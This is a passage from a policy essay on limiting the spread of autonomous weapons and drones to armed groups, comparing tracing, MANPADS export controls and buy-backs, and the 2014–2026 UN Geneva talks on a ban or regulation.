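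A recovered drone can contain software and flight records, which no rifle has. After drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, Russia's defence ministry said that data from the captured aircraft had revealed where they took off. The software in the Molniya drones that Ukraine recovered in 2026 showed which objects they were looking for. Such records are better evidence of who attacked, and how, than of who supplied the drone. They are easily lost in a crash, and a careful builder can encrypt them or leave them out.

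Investigators have had their best tracing results with components. Conflict Armament Research, for example, traced parts from captured Shahed drones to a few large distributors. Components can be easier to trace than old rifles because a part may be only months old, so the sellers still have their records and can remember the customer.

Ginn is right that investigators can't use a single number to trace a drone throughout its life, but this matters less than it would for a rifle because small drones don't last long and their many parts give investigators several chances to find a supplier. Acting on the result is harder. A successful rifle trace usually leads to an official or dealer who broke a rule, whereas a trace of a drone motor may lead to a shop that sold it legally to a stranger.

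Tracing is most promising for drones that factories build by the thousand, because their makers buy repeatedly through the same distributors. It will rarely help with a militia that orders 50 motors. Tampering with a digital identifier is the closest of Ginn's proposed offences to existing law, since the Firearms Protocol already treats removing a gun's markings as a crime. An offence of modifying drones would be much harder to write, because hobbyists, farmers and rescue services modify them too.

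### The missiles that governments did restrain

MANPADS, shoulder-fired missiles that can bring down an aircraft, show that a small, portable weapon does not have to spread as the rifle did. The Soviet Union licensed allies to make them, as it did with rifles, and both superpowers supplied them to armed groups, but few such groups have had more than a handful.

Small Arms Survey's 2007 count of production found no unlicensed production of MANPADS other than Soviet designs. Apart from Russia, it listed China, France, Sweden and the United States as owners of the technology, and these four had passed it to only six other countries. The count covers only designs made in foreign factories, so it leaves out states such as Britain and Japan that made their own missiles but had not passed on the design.

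The Soviet designs were a large exception. The Soviet Union had licensed nine countries to make its missiles, and six, including Bulgaria, China and North Korea, continued after their licences expired. The Survey also reported that China had probably licensed its unlicensed copy of the Soviet Strela missile to Pakistan. But hardly anyone outside this group of former licensees could copy a missile.

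#### Export rules, destruction and buy-backs

Governments tightened the rules after terrorists launched two shoulder-fired missiles (MANPADS) at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, in November 2002 and missed. In 2003 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia and the United States, agreed to export MANPADS only to governments or their agents. Exporters have to consider whether the buyer can guard the missiles, and buyers should store the missiles apart from their firing mechanisms. The members also agreed to build features that prevent unauthorised use into new designs as the technology became available, an early version of the locks on Ukrainian guidance modules.

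Governments also reduced the number of missiles that could be stolen or diverted. The US government says it has helped more than 30 countries destroy over 30,000 missiles since 2003. Destroying 30,000 AK-type rifles would eliminate less than 0.05% of those ever made.

The CIA sent about 2,300 Stinger missiles to the Afghan resistance in the 1980s, and around 600 were still missing in 1996, according to Steve Coll's *Ghost Wars* (2004). The agency offered $80,000 to $150,000 for each one, so buying them all back would have cost between $48 million and $90 million. A government worried about its airliners could afford that, and the sellers could not simply order replacements. A buy-back of small drones would fail because the sellers could replace them. If it paid less than the shop price, few owners would sell, and if it paid more, they could buy a new drone with the money.

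#### The leaks

These controls did not prevent every leak. By American estimates, Muammar Gaddafi's government had acquired about 20,000 MANPADS, and some left Libya with the rifles after 2011. Syrian rebels captured some missiles and received others from foreign supporters. In June 2014, Russian-backed separatists shot down a Ukrainian military transport plane as it approached Luhansk, killing all 49 people on board.

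Dozens of armed groups are thought to have had shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles (MANPADS) over several decades, while hundreds attacked with drones in the five years to 2025. Old missiles become unreliable and their special batteries are hard to replace, so leaked missiles don't supply a market for as long as leaked rifles do.

#### Which conditions hold for autonomous weapons

MANPADS were easier to restrain than rifles because they were complex, few countries could make them, and governments shared a fear of losing airliners. Complexity does little to limit the spread of small autonomous weapons, because builders can buy the difficult parts ready-made. It does more to limit long-range ones, which also require engines, navigation equipment and test ranges.

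There are also so many makers that an agreement among a few exporters would miss most of the market. More than 200 drone manufacturers already use technology from just two companies in one country, The Fourth Law and its partner Odd Systems. Such an agreement might still cover the most advanced systems, which Simpson also considered easier to control in his reply to the 2015 letter.

Governments could still come to share a fear of autonomous weapons. Drone sightings closed the Copenhagen and Munich airports for hours in autumn 2025, and no government would want an armed group to attack an airliner with a drone that finds its own target. So far, there has been no autonomous weapons attack comparable to the 2002 missile attack on an airliner in Mombasa.

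The MANPADS rules also required less than a ban would, since governments kept their missiles and promised only to keep them away from armed groups. States that refuse to give up autonomous weapons could make the same promise, at least for finished weapons and guidance modules built for military use.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on how armies may use them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Informal expert meetings began in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

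In 2023 the parties asked the experts to write the elements of an agreement but left open whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over the next three years. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon can meet this description even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

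This wording would leave out most of the drones in Ukraine, including those with terminal guidance. It would probably cover the Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, because its software reportedly selected the target within an area its operators had chosen.

The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should, for example, limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure that they can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself.

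The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after late changes. In the discussion a few days later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were missing. France said the missing subjects included legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Both statements appear in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report understated the group's progress, but considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

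#### The decision of 21 November 2026

The parties then met in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026).

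The conference agreed on 21 November to develop new rules within two years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that its chair, Julien Thöni, said the parties would start drafting an international instrument. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute objected that states had agreed only to keep talking for a 14th year, according to ABC News.

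Both descriptions are defensible. The earlier mandate produced a list of elements, and drafting an instrument goes further. But the consensus rule still applies, so the states that blocked a commitment to binding rules in November can do so again in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the convention, which requires a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties (currently 65 states) agree to a proposal for one. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, points out that the conference would be open to all states. The roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules would have enough votes if two thirds of them are parties to the convention and voted for the conference.

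Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority a few days later. Russia did not join the treaty, and the United States never ratified it. A treaty on autonomous weapons that bypassed these two governments would probably have the same weakness.

### A ban, regulation or existing law

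The usual treaty proposal would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The case for acting early rests partly on a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which prohibited blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) cites the protocol as proof that preventive rules can work, and warns that control will be far harder once autonomous weapons are in wide use.

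The ban on blinding lasers is a weak precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, and they could still use other lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. An autonomous drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link solves one of the main problems in the war in Ukraine, so an army would lose much more by giving it up.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a better guide to how a ban might affect armed groups. Legal trade in these mines almost disappeared, and more than 50 armed groups pledged through the Swiss organisation Geneva Call not to use them. Other groups made their own. A ban on autonomous weapons could similarly shrink the supply of factory-made ones and set a standard that some groups would accept to gain recognition. It would do less to stop groups building their own from commercial drones and free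 software. The mine ban also weakened when its members felt threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave it in 2025, citing the danger from Russia.

Regulation would let armies keep autonomous weapons that they can use lawfully, so it is easier for a military power to accept than a ban. The United States has been willing to discuss such measures in detail, although it opposed a binding commitment in November. Some of these rules could also make diverted weapons less useful to thieves and looters, for example by requiring armies to buy only weapons that they can deactivate or that disable themselves after a set time. However, the experts proposed these features to protect civilians during an attack, so a feature that satisfied the rule might not stop a thief from launching the weapon.

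Russia argues for relying on existing law, saying that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI. Its delegate said in September that there was no convincing case for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons might reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. India supports further talks on the agreed elements but warned against stigmatising the technology (United Nations).

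Russia is right that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. It also binds armed groups, so a militia that attacks a market with an autonomous drone is committing a war crime. But the law of war mainly governs how people fight, and it is ignored by many of the groups that worry governments most. Existing law also lets each state decide how much human control is enough, which Austria fears will lead to many conflicting interpretations.

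None of the three approaches, as governments now present them, deals directly with how armed groups get the weapons. Under the December draft, states are to refrain from transferring autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law. Most drones can be used in compliance with it, so a government could give one to a militia without breaking that rule. The draft has no provisions on marking, tracing or preventing diversion, which are the main subjects of the small arms agreements.

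A clause modelled on the rules for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles (MANPADS) would be fairly easy to add for finished autonomous weapons. It could allow transfers only to governments, require secure storage and call for features that prevent unauthorised use. It would not cover parts from ordinary shops or software that is already public. But armies could keep their autonomous weapons, and Russia and the United States have both accepted such limits for MANPADS.
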